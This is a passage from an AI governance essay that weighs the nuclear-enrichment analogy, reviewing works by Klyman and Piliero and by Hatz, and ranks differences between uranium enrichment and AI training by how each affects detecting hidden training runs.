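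Klyman and Piliero accept one important similarity, that both technologies need a physical input which few countries can produce or obtain in quantity. They doubt that governments can stop models from spreading after training and would rather limit how states use them. Their examples of such limits include the Outer Space Treaty and a 2015 promise by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property through hacking. These limits may be useful, but they don't help detect hidden training runs.

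*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts for analyzing rivalry, provides warnings from approaches that failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One such failure was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In one account she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Using history this way is easier to defend than copying the IAEA, but it can't show how well a particular monitoring method would work on chips.

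### Which differences matter most for detection

The table ranks the differences by how much each changes what the history of enrichment suggests about detection. The ranking is a judgment because no one has measured these effects together.

| Rank | Difference | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute needed for a given capability keeps falling | Much harder: any minimum size worth searching for goes out of date |
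| 2 | Models can be copied, and training leaves no lasting residue | Harder: discovery has to come before training ends |
| 3 | Few companies can make advanced chips | Easier: purchases and production are better evidence |
| 4 | Data centers can change tasks quickly | Harder at declared sites: monitoring has to be continuous |
| 5 | Training can use several sites | Harder to spot each site, but there are more sites to find |
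| 6 | Small clusters may lag behind the leaders | No easier to find them, but late discovery may do less harm |
| 7 | Chips have many civil uses | Somewhat harder: more false leads and more private data to protect |
| 8 | No treaty provides for inspection | Little change from outside, but no right to look inside |

Falling compute requirements rank first because they also weaken the oversight methods that still work when the hardware changes. Even if authorities tracked every new chip, older chips they had failed to trace could train more capable models each year. Concentrated chip production ranks below model copying because it helps only with chips that authorities can still track, while a copied model may need only a few chips that someone already owns.

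The lack of a treaty comes last here because it does not change the heat, power use or purchases that outsiders can observe, and because governments can write a treaty but cannot bring back a signature that better technology has removed. It would rank much higher in a list of political obstacles.
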